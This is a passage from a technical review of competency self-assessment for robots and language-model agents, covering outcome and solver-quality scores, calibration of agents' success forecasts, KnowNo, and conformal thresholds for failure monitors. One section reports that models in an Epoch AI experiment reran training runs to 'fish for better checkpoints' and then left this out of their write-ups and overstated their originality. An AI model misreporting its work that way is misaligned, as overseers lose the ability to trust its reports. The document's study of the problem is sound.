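| Expected outcomes | By how much will trips beat or miss the target? | Simulate trips with the robot's own plan |
| Past experience | How did similar trips go? | No general method |

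Israelsen and colleagues work out only solver quality and expected outcomes in detail. For expected outcomes, the program simulates many trips and compares each with a target that a person sets. Let $U$ be the average amount by which trips beat the target, counting a miss as zero, and $L$ the average amount by which they miss it, counting a success as zero. The score is

$$\frac{U-L}{U+L}$$

The score runs from −1, when every trip misses the target, to 1, when every trip beats it. Suppose 90% of trips arrive 4 minutes early and 10% arrive 30 minutes late. Then $U$ is 3.6 and $L$ is 3, so the score is only 0.09, although nine trips in ten succeed. The low score is a useful warning if a sample spoils gradually. If any delay over the limit ruins the sample, the 90% success rate is more relevant, and a variant of the score that ignores the size of each margin gives 0.8. Very different risks can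 produce the same score, so a hospital should also look at the simulated arrival times.

### Comparing a planner with a stronger one

Solver quality is the score that directly assesses planning shortcuts. Ideally, it would compare the robot's plan with the best possible plan, but the robot uses shortcuts because it can't calculate that plan. Israelsen and colleagues instead compare the robot's plan with one from a *reference planner*, which uses much more time or memory than the robot has.

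Even the reference may take too long to run before every trip. They get around this by running it in advance and learning to predict how well it does:

1. Run the reference planner on many training tasks, simulate its plans, and record the average and the spread of the rewards.
2. Train a model to predict those two numbers from features of the task, such as the number of junctions and the chance that the vehicle goes where it means to.
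3. Before a new task, simulate the robot's own planner and record its average and spread.
4. Compare them with the prediction for the reference planner.

Let $\mu_p$ be the average reward of the robot's planner, $\mu_r$ that of the reference, and $R$ the difference between the highest and lowest rewards in the training tasks. Let $D$ be the Hellinger distance between the two sets of rewards, which is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Then

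$$M = \pm D\sqrt{\frac{|\mu_p-\mu_r|}{R}}, \qquad \text{solver quality} = \frac{2}{1+e^{-5M}}$$

where the sign is positive if the robot's planner has the higher average. (The printed formulas reverse the sign and divide $M$ by 5, which doesn't fit the paper's own description and examples.) A score of 1 means that the planners do equally well, a score near 0 means that the robot's planner is much worse, and a score near 2 means that it is much better.

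Suppose rewards in the training tasks range from 0 to 100, and the reference averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10. A planner that averages 70 with the same standard deviation scores 0.74, while one that averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20 scores 0.16. The range $R$ keeps trivial differences from affecting the score too much. If one planner always earns 1 point and the other always earns 2, their rewards never overlap, but the difference is negligible when rewards can reach the thousands.

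In the test problem, a doughnut truck had to reach its destination before a motorcycle gang caught it. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the planner, a Monte Carlo tree search, looked. On a map with 13 junctions, searches of 6 to 10 steps did about as well as the 9-step reference, and searches of 1 to 3 steps did much worse. On a map with 45 junctions, only searches of 22 and 28 steps matched the reference, which looked 25 steps ahead. Searches of 7 and 10 steps did very badly there, even though they had been long enough for the small map.

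On the large map, a one-step search scored 0.83, well above searches of 4 to 19 steps. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the intermediate searches looked far enough ahead to make the truck hesitate, which lost points for delay, while the one-step search kept it moving. A slightly longer horizon could likewise make a hospital robot perform worse, so the hospital should test the new setting instead of assuming it is an improvement.

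These comparisons ran the reference planner directly. For others, the researchers trained neural networks on 341 random road maps to predict the reference planner's rewards. A 3-step search did slightly better than the predicted result of the 8-step reference when the truck went in its chosen direction 25% of the time, and slightly worse when it did so 75% of the time. A score above 1 can therefore indicate that the reference is weak in those conditions.

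The predictor is also a learned model, so it may be wrong about a building unlike the training maps. It describes rewards by an average and a spread, which is a rough fit when the truck either arrives or gets caught, with few outcomes in between. The comparison also depends on which planner is used as the reference. In the chain of ten choices where UCT fails, a longer run of the same search might also stop at the first point, and the comparison would miss the error. Checking all 1,024 sequences would find the better reward. The hospital could build small problems of this kind to test its planner against an exact answer.

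Solver quality also helps to interpret the outcome score. On one map where a good plan usually succeeded, an unfinished plan missed the target in every simulated run. The outcome score of −1 was correct for that plan, but a dispatcher who saw only this score could have concluded that the roads were impassable, when the truck only needed more time to plan.

### How people use a robot's estimate

An estimate is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) summarises a study in which 255 paid online participants acted as dispatchers for the doughnut truck. For each of 40 maps, they decided whether to send the truck. Losing it carried a much heavier penalty than cancelling a delivery. People who saw the outcome score, the solver score or both earned clearly higher totals than people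 who saw neither. They took about as long to decide, and their trust in the truck rose only a little.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 155 participants guided a simulated robot past craters and debris. They could drive it themselves, let it drive or abandon the task. Before some tasks, the robot displayed its confidence, from "very bad" to "very good", based on 100 simulated runs.

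Failures fell, but more tasks were abandoned. Giving up was often sensible, because the penalty was 3 points, compared with 5 for a failure. In a hospital, however, someone still has to carry the samples from an abandoned trip, so a trial there should count abandoned trips separately.

People drove the robot themselves more when it reported low confidence and left more to it when it reported high confidence. Some participants saw randomly chosen confidence labels, and they tended to follow those too. A bad estimate could therefore do more harm than none, by persuading a porter to leave the robot alone when it needs help. Accurate reports changed participants' behaviour but did not significantly raise their stated trust, so asking hospital staff whether they trust the robot would be a poor way to find out how much they rely on its estimates.

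### When the forecast shares the robot's mistakes

The main objection to these methods is that errors in the model carry over into the forecast. Suppose a trip has ten stretches that normally take 40 seconds each, with a standard deviation of 5, and the limit is 480 seconds. A worn wheel now makes every stretch take 58 seconds, so the trip will really take 580. A version of ET-GOA that watches travel times detects that the first stretch was unexpectedly slow and simulates the remaining nine. But its model still uses the normal average of 40 seconds for each, so it predicts a total of 418 seconds and reports near-certain success. After four stretches, all flagged as slow, it still gives a 74% chance of arriving on time. The estimate first falls below half after the fifth stretch, when it drops to 19%.

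Assumption-alignment tracking would do better here if its stored runs included some with a worn wheel. Those runs would have a ratio of about 1.45, which gives the correct 580 seconds after the first stretch. Without them, it could be just as wrong. The robot could also correct its model by replacing the 40 seconds with the times it just measured. A surprise that keeps returning after each new forecast is a good sign that the model needs correcting, and the robot should not report high confidence until then.

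Solver quality has the same weakness, though it is less obvious. If the robot's planner and the reference both use a model in which the gripper always picks up the cube, comparing them can't reveal that the real gripper misses. A stronger planner may even exploit the model's errors more thoroughly. Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge that they calculated both scores assuming that the model and the understanding of the task were already right.

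The study with 155 participants seems to contain an example. Some of its robots took a random action half the time, but the simulations behind the reports, as the paper describes them, always used the robot's best driving. If so, the calculated reports were too optimistic for those robots.

Israelsen and colleagues accept that data from a robot's own model of its task may be untrustworthy, and offer three safeguards. First, people can compare the scores, since a low score for model validity is a reason to doubt a high score for expected outcomes. Second, a person sets the target, so the robot can't lower it to make a task look easier. Third, the hospital can compare forecasts with real results, for example with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the robot predicts 90% before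 every trip but succeeds on 70% of them, its Brier score is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 it would have received for predicting 70%.

The third reply is the strongest because it uses evidence from outside the model. The first reply depends on a validity score that needs records of real trips, so it gives no protection on the robot's first day in a new building. The second reply fixes the target but leaves the simulated trips as wrong as before.

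Israelsen and colleagues also raise an objection to methods that check assumptions one by one. A complicated robot relies on more assumptions than anyone can list, and checking them could take more computation than the robot's actual work. A broken assumption also may not cause a failure. The stored ratios in assumption-alignment tracking largely solve this last problem, because an assumption that made no difference in past runs will have little effect on the forecast.

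Cao and colleagues rely on the progress checkers to catch problems caused by missing assumptions. These checkers flag a robot that is moving too slowly, even if no other checker covers the cause. This works for delays but not for sudden accidents, since a robot about to drive in front of a bed may be making good progress. Listed assumptions also need checkers. In the maze study, the researchers listed the camera's position as an assumption but had no checker for it, although moving the camera is one of the changes that hurt learned policies most in LIBERO-Plus.

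A list can also grow through use. In *iAm.md* (2026), an AI agent writes the code for a robot's task, including checks on whether the robot can do it. When a failure exposes a false assumption, the agent revises the checks and keeps them for later requests. The agent completed its first task in 50 minutes, after 22 failed steps, when it had a document describing the robot. Without the document, it had 48 failed steps and still hadn't finished when it reached its 110-minute limit. These appear to be single attempts, so luck may explain part of the difference. A second, changed request took 94 minutes even with the saved checks, though it may have been harder. Each new check also requires at least one failure, which is acceptable if a gripper misses a block but not if a robot hits a patient.

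Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, add a second model that estimates whether the first forecast is correct. The hospital robot could then report a 90% chance of arriving on time and warn that similar forecasts have often been wrong. The second model also learns from past runs, so it can detect situations in which forecasts have failed before, but both models may be wrong when a new kind of failure occurs.

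## Language-model agents judging their own chances of success

A language model can estimate its chances of success when asked, without a simulator, checkers or stored runs. Agents built on these models now write software, run experiments and control some robots.

Language-model agents are approximate planners. A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model reads the task and the record so far, then writes a command. A program carries out the command and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. To choose good commands, the model has to predict what each one will do, and it bases those predictions largely on its training text. It usually follows one promising line of action and revises it when something unexpected happens, much as FF-Replan does. This works well when the agent can undo its mistakes, but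 not when a mistake is permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Suppose the hospital uses an agent to turn nurses' requests into commands for the delivery robot. The agent may expect the "deliver" command to return an error if the handover fails, because well-written software usually does. But the robot's software returns "complete" as soon as the robot reaches the laboratory door, so the agent tells the nurse the sample has arrived even if the handover fails.

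### Three ways to get an estimate

The easiest way to get an agent's estimate of its chances of success is to ask it for a probability before, during or after the task. However, the agent generates this probability as text. Unlike FaMSeC's outcome score, which is calculated from a count of simulated trips, a stated 80% need not come from counting anything.

Another way to estimate an agent's chance of success is to run the same task several times and measure how often the attempts agree. If nine out of ten attempts choose the same lift, that choice is probably more reliable than if they split five to five. The comparison has to ignore differences that don't matter, since two correct programs can look quite different. Semantic entropy, introduced by Kuhn and colleagues in 2023, groups written answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. As with an ensemble, all the attempts can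 make the same mistake. If someone closed the east lift this morning and the agent has no record of it, all ten attempts may choose that lift. For a physical task such as a delivery, the agent can repeat the planning but not the delivery itself.

The third way is to have the model, or a copy of it, review the finished work. The reviewer has much more evidence, including error messages and test results, but it may overlook the same problems as the model that did the work.

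### Why calibration isn't enough

An agent is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it succeeds. If it gives itself an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, it should succeed at about 80 of them. An agent that succeeds at only 50 is overconfident.

An agent's forecasts can be calibrated and still be useless for deciding which tasks to hand to a person. Suppose two agents each handle 100 deliveries, of which 70 succeed. The first agent gives every delivery a 70% chance. The second gives 60 deliveries a 90% chance, and 54 of them succeed. It gives the other 40 a 40% chance, and 16 succeed. Both agents are perfectly calibrated. If human porters take over the 40 deliveries the second agent rates lowest and complete them all, failures drop from 30 to 6. The first agent's forecasts are all the same, so the porters would have to pick 40 at random, leaving about 18 failures.

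A common measure of this ability is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. This *ranking score* is 50% for the first agent and 79% for the second. An agent with the opposite problem might give every success 99% and every failure 98%. Its ranking score is 100%, but it is badly overconfident about the failures. This problem is much easier to fix, because a hospital with records of past deliveries can learn to treat 98% as a warning.

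### Forecasts before the work starts

Much of this research builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues. They trained language models to predict the probability that each model knew the answer to a question. The models did this fairly well but were less well calibrated on kinds of questions they had not trained on. An agent's task is harder to forecast because it can take dozens of steps, and success depends on files and programs that the agent has not yet examined.

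In a simpler first experiment for *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

They then tested whether experience of failure helps. Each model received nine offers of work in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them, which meant that accepting every offer would earn nothing on average. A forecast 70% chance of success, however, implies an expected profit of 40 cents. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious about acting on its forecasts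 and learned to accept only about half the offers. Its profits rose, even though its forecasts stayed too high and its ranking score did not improve. All the models made roughly sensible decisions given their own forecasts, so the bad decisions came mainly from the forecasts.

Longer tasks produce larger errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes an average of 107 lines across about four files. A copy of each model predicted whether the agent would succeed, once before the work, when it could read the code but not run it, and again after seeing the finished changes. In a third version, the copy had to look for bugs in the finished changes before predicting.

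| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Agreement among the models did not make their predictions reliable. Before attempting the tasks, all three made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of them, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. This shows that separately trained models can be overconfident about the same tasks. The forecasts came from different models, so the result doesn't directly test agreement among repeated attempts.

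### Forecasts during the work

Agents' forecasts of their own success do not always improve as they work through a task. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every command on 499 software tasks, with up to 70 commands per task. Only four models had a significantly better ranking score after submitting their work than after the first command. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on tasks they went on to solve than on tasks they went on to fail, so their early forecasts separated the two groups better than their later ones.

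Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence moved the other way. They had a copy of the model forecast success from the agent's progress a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each task. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, while its true success rate was 27%. The forecast fell on 97% of tasks, and it fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded than on those that failed. Gemini's ranking score rose from 49% to 64% over the same period, but GPT's stayed near 53%.

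The studies used different models and tasks. In one, the agent forecast its own success, while in the other a copy of the agent watched from outside. Either difference could explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. In both, a change in confidence was often a poor sign of how the run would end. If the hospital agent's confidence drops from 60% to 40% during every delivery, an alarm set at 50% would go off every time, even when the delivery succeeds.

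### Reviewing finished work

Reviewing the finished changes gave a slightly lower ranking score than forecasting from the task alone: 58% versus 62% for GPT, 51% versus 53% for Gemini, and 55% versus 64% for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but it is surprising that seeing the solution didn't help.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that reviewers become more confident when a solution looks plausible. In one task, the agent had to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the forecast chance of success was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name that the browser's engine used for the setting. The reviewer raised its forecast to 82% after seeing a tidy set of changes, but the changes failed.

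Asking the reviewer to look for bugs can help. In another task, the agent had to make a library website return an extra identifier for each book. An ordinary reviewer saw that the agent had added the identifier to the right list and gave the change an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that a later function would still leave the identifier out and gave the change a 25% chance, and the change did fail.

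Across all the tasks, though, asking GPT to hunt for bugs lowered its forecasts by about the same amount for good changes (11 percentage points) as for bad ones (12). This improved its calibration but not how well it ranked good changes above bad ones, so subtracting 12 points from every ordinary forecast would have worked about as well. Claude's forecasts fell by 16 points for bad changes and 8 for good ones, which suggests that it was finding real faults, though the difference could be due to chance. The bug hunt cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 for an ordinary review.

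The overconfidence can't be mainly due to models favouring work they recognise as their own, because all the forecasts were too high, whoever had done the work. On 25 tasks, GPT rated its own changes 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. Over the full 100 tasks, GPT's changes succeeded more often than Gemini's.

### Whether newer models do better

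Newer, more capable models are not reliably better at judging their own chances of success. On the short Python tasks, Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models tended to be less overconfident and better at ranking tasks by their chance of success, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend. On the longer software tasks, models trained to reason at length before answering were no better at judging themselves.

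More recent results are somewhat more encouraging. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, a leading model with downloadable weights, with two much smaller models on tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. On one set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.2's forecasts of its own success were 13 percentage points too high on average, versus 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set of 89 tasks, all three models' forecasts fell, but by less than their success rates did.

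GLM-5.2's 13 points can't be compared directly with the 39 points of GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews. GLM-5.2 succeeded on 73% of its tasks, so its average forecast could be at most 27 points too high, while GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of much harder tasks and could be up to 65 points too high. None of these three studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

Training can directly improve an agent's forecasts of its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step of simulated, text-based household tasks. The basic reward for each forecast is 1 minus its Brier score, measured against whether the whole task succeeds, so the agent gets the highest average reward by stating its true chance of success. Training with variants of this reward cut the average gap between stated confidence and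 actual success from 42 percentage points to under 12, without making the agent worse at the tasks.

Most of the improvement in ranking came from the agent recognising which tasks it would fail. The agent found it much harder to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Such a forecast could help the hospital decide whether to give the robot a delivery, but it would be less useful for deciding when to interrupt one.

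Hathidara also shows that such a monitor is easy to overrate. In tests on recorded runs, training raised the ranking score from 52% to 68% on the household tasks. But a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output, not its stated confidence, scored 79%. Failed runs tend to last longer, so reaching a late step is a sign of failure. A fair test should therefore compare successful and failed runs at the same step.

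### Reports that leave out the bad news

An agent may also report more success than its own record supports. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training language models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) compare the results with a recently published method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

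The write-ups gave a much better impression than the work deserved. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a high score by luck. This is another case of the optimizer's curse. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also overstated how original their methods were.

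Better calibration might not have prevented this, because the models' notes show they had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye leave open how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Either way, the write-up alone would have misled readers, but they could have found the problem in the full record.

Epoch AI also tests models on work that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models averaged 65% by the standards Epoch applies to human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch's tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. An agent's work therefore needs checking even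 when its model has a high benchmark score.

Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026) describes a test by Sayash Kapoor's group at Princeton in which an agent reviewed its own work too leniently. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing to investigate each of two questions from recent research papers. It ran hundreds of experiments and caught some of its own fabrications, but it settled on hypotheses too early and left much of its time and computing unused. The researchers who wrote the original papers gave its work 1 and 2 points out of 6.

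### Asking for help when several actions remain plausible

A robot doesn't always need a forecast for the whole task. Sometimes it only needs to recognise that the next step is unclear. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023 in *Robots That Ask for Help*, works like this:

1. A language model reads the request and a description of the scene, and proposes several possible next actions as a multiple-choice list.
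2. The program reads off the probability that the model assigns to each letter on the list.
3. It keeps every action whose probability is above a threshold, which it sets in advance with a statistical method called conformal prediction.
4. If only one action remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose a nurse tells the hospital robot to "take this to the lab", and the site has two laboratories. The model gives haematology 50%, microbiology 40%, the pharmacy 6% and "something else" 4%. If the threshold is 20%, only the two laboratories pass it, so the robot asks which one the nurse meant. If the nurse says "take this blood count to the lab", haematology might get 95%, and the robot would go there without asking.

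This method suits ambiguous requests because the person who made the request can usually clarify it in seconds. It also doesn't require the model to put its confidence into words. It helps much less when the model is confidently wrong. If haematology moved to another building yesterday and the model has no record of the move, the old address could still get 95%, and the robot would go there without asking. The guarantee that comes with the threshold also depends on new requests resembling those the designers used to set it.

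### Turning failures into checks

The language model in KnowNo may also propose something that its robot can't do. The agent in *iAm.md* tries to avoid this by consulting a document about the robot's body, sensors and software. Anything that can't be established appears there as unknown. For example, the robot's software can confirm that the gripper closed as commanded, but no sensor measures whether it is still holding the object, so the document lists that as unknown. In the hospital, the same distinction would stop the agent from treating "complete" as proof of delivery.

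Before acting, the agent checks that it has the object's location and that the robot has the equipment and software the task requires. If something is missing, it reports that the task is blocked. After a failure, the agent adds new checks as code, so they run every time and don't depend on its memory.

The agent used GPT-5.6 Sol to control a simulated robot. With the document, 4 of its 10 attempts to grasp a drink can succeeded. Without it, all 19 attempts failed, and the agent had to discover the arm's limits by trial and error. When the task changed to moving a cube across a table, the agent raised the robot's torso, confirmed that the arm had enough room, and reused an arm position it had already tested. Eight of its 13 grasps succeeded.

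A separate procedure, rather than the agent's own judgment, decided whether the agent had finished. It reset the simulator, ran the program without help and checked the result. The hospital could apply the same idea to the tube that gets stuck in the compartment. After the first such failure, the agent might add a check that the compartment weighs less after the handover than before. This check would need a scale and would still miss a tube handed to the wrong laboratory.

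### Self-reports and outside tests

Suvarna and colleagues directly compare review with an outside test. Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each of 100 tasks. Different models read the records of those attempts and, for each task, picked the one they judged most likely to have succeeded.

| How the attempt was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 42.0% |
| Review by Qwen3.5-9B itself | 54.2% |
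| Review by Tmax-9B | 55.4% |
| Review by GLM-5.2 | 64.6% |
| The task's own test | 85.0% |

Self-review was better than picking at random, but it achieved only 28% of the gain the test made possible, while a stronger reviewer achieved 53%. In one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 as successes. The reviewers could only read the records, and Suvarna and colleagues suggest they might do better if they could write and run their own tests.

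An outside test may check the wrong thing, and an agent that can repeat it freely can raise its score by luck, as both models did in Epoch's experiment. The final test should therefore be one that the agent can't choose or rerun. A test of the result also comes after the work, so a laboratory scan can confirm that a tube arrived but can't help the hospital decide whether to send the robot.

For that decision, the agent's forecast should have to beat a simple alternative, the record of past trips. On the SWE-bench Pro tasks, forecasting Claude Opus 4.5's average success rate of 27% for every task would have scored 0.20 on the Brier scale, where lower is better. The best of the model's own forecasts, from the bug hunt, scored 0.26. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the constant forecast would have scored 0.23, compared with 0.31 for the model's best forecasts. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two scores are 0.17 and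 0.51. Even GLM-5.2, with a Brier score of 0.21 on the 100 easier tasks, did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 73%.

The constant forecast relies on hindsight, since nobody knows the average until someone has checked the results. The hospital also can't use it to decide which deliveries to give to a porter. The hospital could get the benefits of both forecasts by recording the agent's forecast before each trip, comparing it with the laboratory's scan afterwards, and correcting future forecasts to match. This would remove most of the overconfidence on familiar trips. But if the corrected forecasts are all close to the average, they add little, and the hospital should choose the porters' trips another way.

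## Setting alarm thresholds and testing the monitor

Monitors and forecasts produce numbers, such as a novelty score or a 60% chance of success, and a threshold turns such a number into a decision about whether the robot should carry on. The right threshold depends on how bad a missed failure would be compared with a false alarm. In the examples below, a higher score means more trouble.

### When failures are rare

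Suppose the hospital robot fails on 1 trip in 1,000. Its monitor catches 95% of failures and raises a false alarm on 2% of successful trips. In 1,000 trips, or 25 days at 40 trips a day, the monitor raises about 21 alarms, of which 20 are false, so fewer than 5% of its alarms correspond to actual failures.

An alarm is still informative, because the chance that the trip will fail is about 4.5% after an alarm, compared with 0.1% before it. But a porter who has answered 20 false alarms may respond slowly to the next one. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1% while the monitor still detected as many failures.

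Published tests can hide this problem because failures are often far more common in them than in ordinary use. *SAFE* (2025), which detects failures from a robot policy's internal features, used 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks on a real arm. If the hospital monitor were tested on equal numbers of successes and failures, 98% of its alarms would be real.

The hospital could choose a higher threshold instead:

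| Threshold | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Missed failures per 1,000 trips | False alarms per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 2% | 0.05 | 20 |
| Higher | 80% | 0.3% | 0.20 | 3 |

Per 1,000 trips, the lower threshold prevents 0.15 more failures but raises 17 more false alarms, or about 113 false alarms for each extra failure prevented. If each false alarm takes 10 minutes of a porter's time, that is about 19 hours, so the lower threshold is worth using only if a failure is worse than losing those hours. Losing a blood sample that a nurse can take again in half an hour is much less serious than that, but injuring a patient is far more serious, so the hospital needs different thresholds for different hazards.

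Balanced accuracy, a common measure in this research, doesn't help with the choice. The lower threshold scores better on it, 96.5% to about 90%, but the measure weights the two error rates equally, so it doesn't account for how rare failures are or how much harm each type of error does.

### Checking hundreds of times per trip

A false-alarm rate can refer to a single check or to a whole trip. If each of 500 checks on a successful trip has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is $1-0.999^{500}$, or 39%. Real checks are not independent, because a score that is high now will probably still be high a quarter of a second later. The true rate per trip is therefore usually lower, but the rate per check is not enough to calculate it.

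Frequent false alarms also make a monitor look better at catching failures. If alarms sound at random on 39% of trips, they sound on 39% of failed trips too, and a simple count records those failures as caught.

The lower and higher thresholds in the earlier results from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* give an idea of the size of the problem. Both had the same target false-alarm rates, from 1% to 10%. The researchers set the lower one separately for each moment of a run, which led to the 35% false-alarm rate, and the higher one from each run's highest score, which led to 13%. (The altered test conditions probably raised both figures.)

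### Setting a threshold from successful trips

A trip raises an alarm exactly when its highest score passes a constant threshold, so working with the highest scores takes care of the repeated checks. *Conformal prediction*, the method that KnowNo uses to decide when to ask for help, then gives a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. For a limit of 5%, it works like this:

1. Record the monitor's scores on 100 successful trips that played no part in building it.
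2. Keep only the highest score from each trip.
3. Sort these 100 scores from lowest to highest, and use the 96th as the threshold.
4. On later trips, raise an alarm whenever the score exceeds the threshold.

The proof is short. Take the highest score of a new successful trip and rank it among the 100 old ones. If the new trip is comparable to the old ones, it is equally likely to have any of the 101 ranks. It exceeds the old 96th score only if it ranks 97th or higher. Five of the 101 ranks are that high, so the chance of a false alarm is 5/101, or 4.95%. (Ties can only reduce it.)

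"Comparable" here means *exchangeable*, that is, every order of the 101 trips is equally likely. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) uses this ranking argument to explain the method. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that the guarantee holds for any score, even if the model behind it is poor. The scores also don't have to follow a bell curve.

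For $n$ trips and a target false alarm rate $\alpha$, rank the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 100 trips and a 5% target, this is the 96th score. Using the 95th would allow false alarms on 6/101 of trips, or 5.9%. The difference matters more with fewer trips. With 10, a new trip has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so no threshold chosen from the recorded scores can guarantee a rate below 9.1%.

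A 5% false-alarm limit needs at least 19 trips. The FIPER researchers had 10 calibration runs for each real-robot task, too few for nine of their ten targets. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which covers another failure detector, omits the small-sample correction, so it calls its false-alarm level approximate.

Even a 5% limit on false alarms would allow the hospital two a day. Setting the limit at 0.1% would require at least 999 successful trips, or about 25 days of work.

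The limit is also an average over all the sets of 100 trips the hospital might have recorded, and any one set may be unusually calm or busy. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) includes a proof that, for independent data, the true false-alarm rate for a given set follows a beta distribution. With the 96th of 100 scores as the threshold, this rate has a 90% chance of being between about 2% and 9%, and a 44% chance of being above 5%.

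The hospital can allow for this by using the 99th score, which gives a 96% chance that the true rate is at most 5%. Recording more trips also helps. With 1,000 trips and the 951st score, the 90% range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%.

### Limiting missed failures

This procedure doesn't limit missed failures. If the score were a random number, the threshold would still keep false alarms to 5%, but the monitor would catch only about 5% of failures. Limiting missed failures requires examples of failures.

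*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies the ranking argument to those examples. Suppose the hospital has records of 19 failed trips. It takes the highest score from each trip and sets the threshold just below the lowest of those 19 scores. A new, comparable failure has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring lower than all of them, so the monitor misses at most 5% of such failures. Only scores from before harm became unavoidable should be used, because otherwise alarms that come too late would count as successful detections.

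Luo and colleagues tested the approach on a driver-warning system and a robot that grasps objects. The approach kept missed failures within the limit, and false alarms stayed below 1% in many of the setups. Results this good depend on a score that clearly separates dangerous cases from safe ones. If the score stayed at its everyday level during even one of the hospital's 19 failures, the threshold would have to drop to that level, and nearly every trip would raise an alarm.

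The two limits can also conflict. If the threshold must be at least 8 to keep false alarms to 5%, but at most 4 to keep missed failures to 5%, no threshold meets both limits. The hospital then has to relax one of the limits or find a better score.

At one failure per 1,000 trips, the robot would take about 16 months to record 19 failures. The hospital would therefore have to stage most of them, and the guarantee covers real failures only if they resemble the staged ones.

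Luo and colleagues also point out that the limit applies to each failure separately, so several missed warnings can happen together. This matters little to a driver who may never face more than one collision, but it could matter to a company with a large fleet. The researchers found little sign of such clustering in two driving datasets.

### When conditions change

Both limits can fail when new trips are no longer comparable to the recorded ones. Ward and colleagues mention worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how people operate the robot, and suggest adjusting or refitting the thresholds in long deployments.

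*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) shows that a threshold set in familiar conditions can work badly in new ones. In one test, a two-armed robot had to fold a towel that started out crumpled, and in another, clean up a spill with a towel of an unfamiliar colour. With thresholds from familiar conditions, some monitors flagged nearly every successful run. The robot was often slower or jerkier in the new conditions even when it succeeded, which raised its scores. Thresholds from successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but the hospital could collect such runs only after a change, so it would have no reliable threshold in the meantime. The familiar thresholds did work well in simulation when the camera moved up by 10 centimetres during a run.

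Another approach is to prepare for changes in advance. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added distracting objects and reworded instructions, then used the altered runs both to train a failure detector and to set its threshold. The detector's F1 score combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are real. Across four combinations of policy and setting, using the altered runs only for the threshold raised F1 by 0.4 to 4 percentage points. Using them for training as well raised it by 1.4 to 13.3 points.

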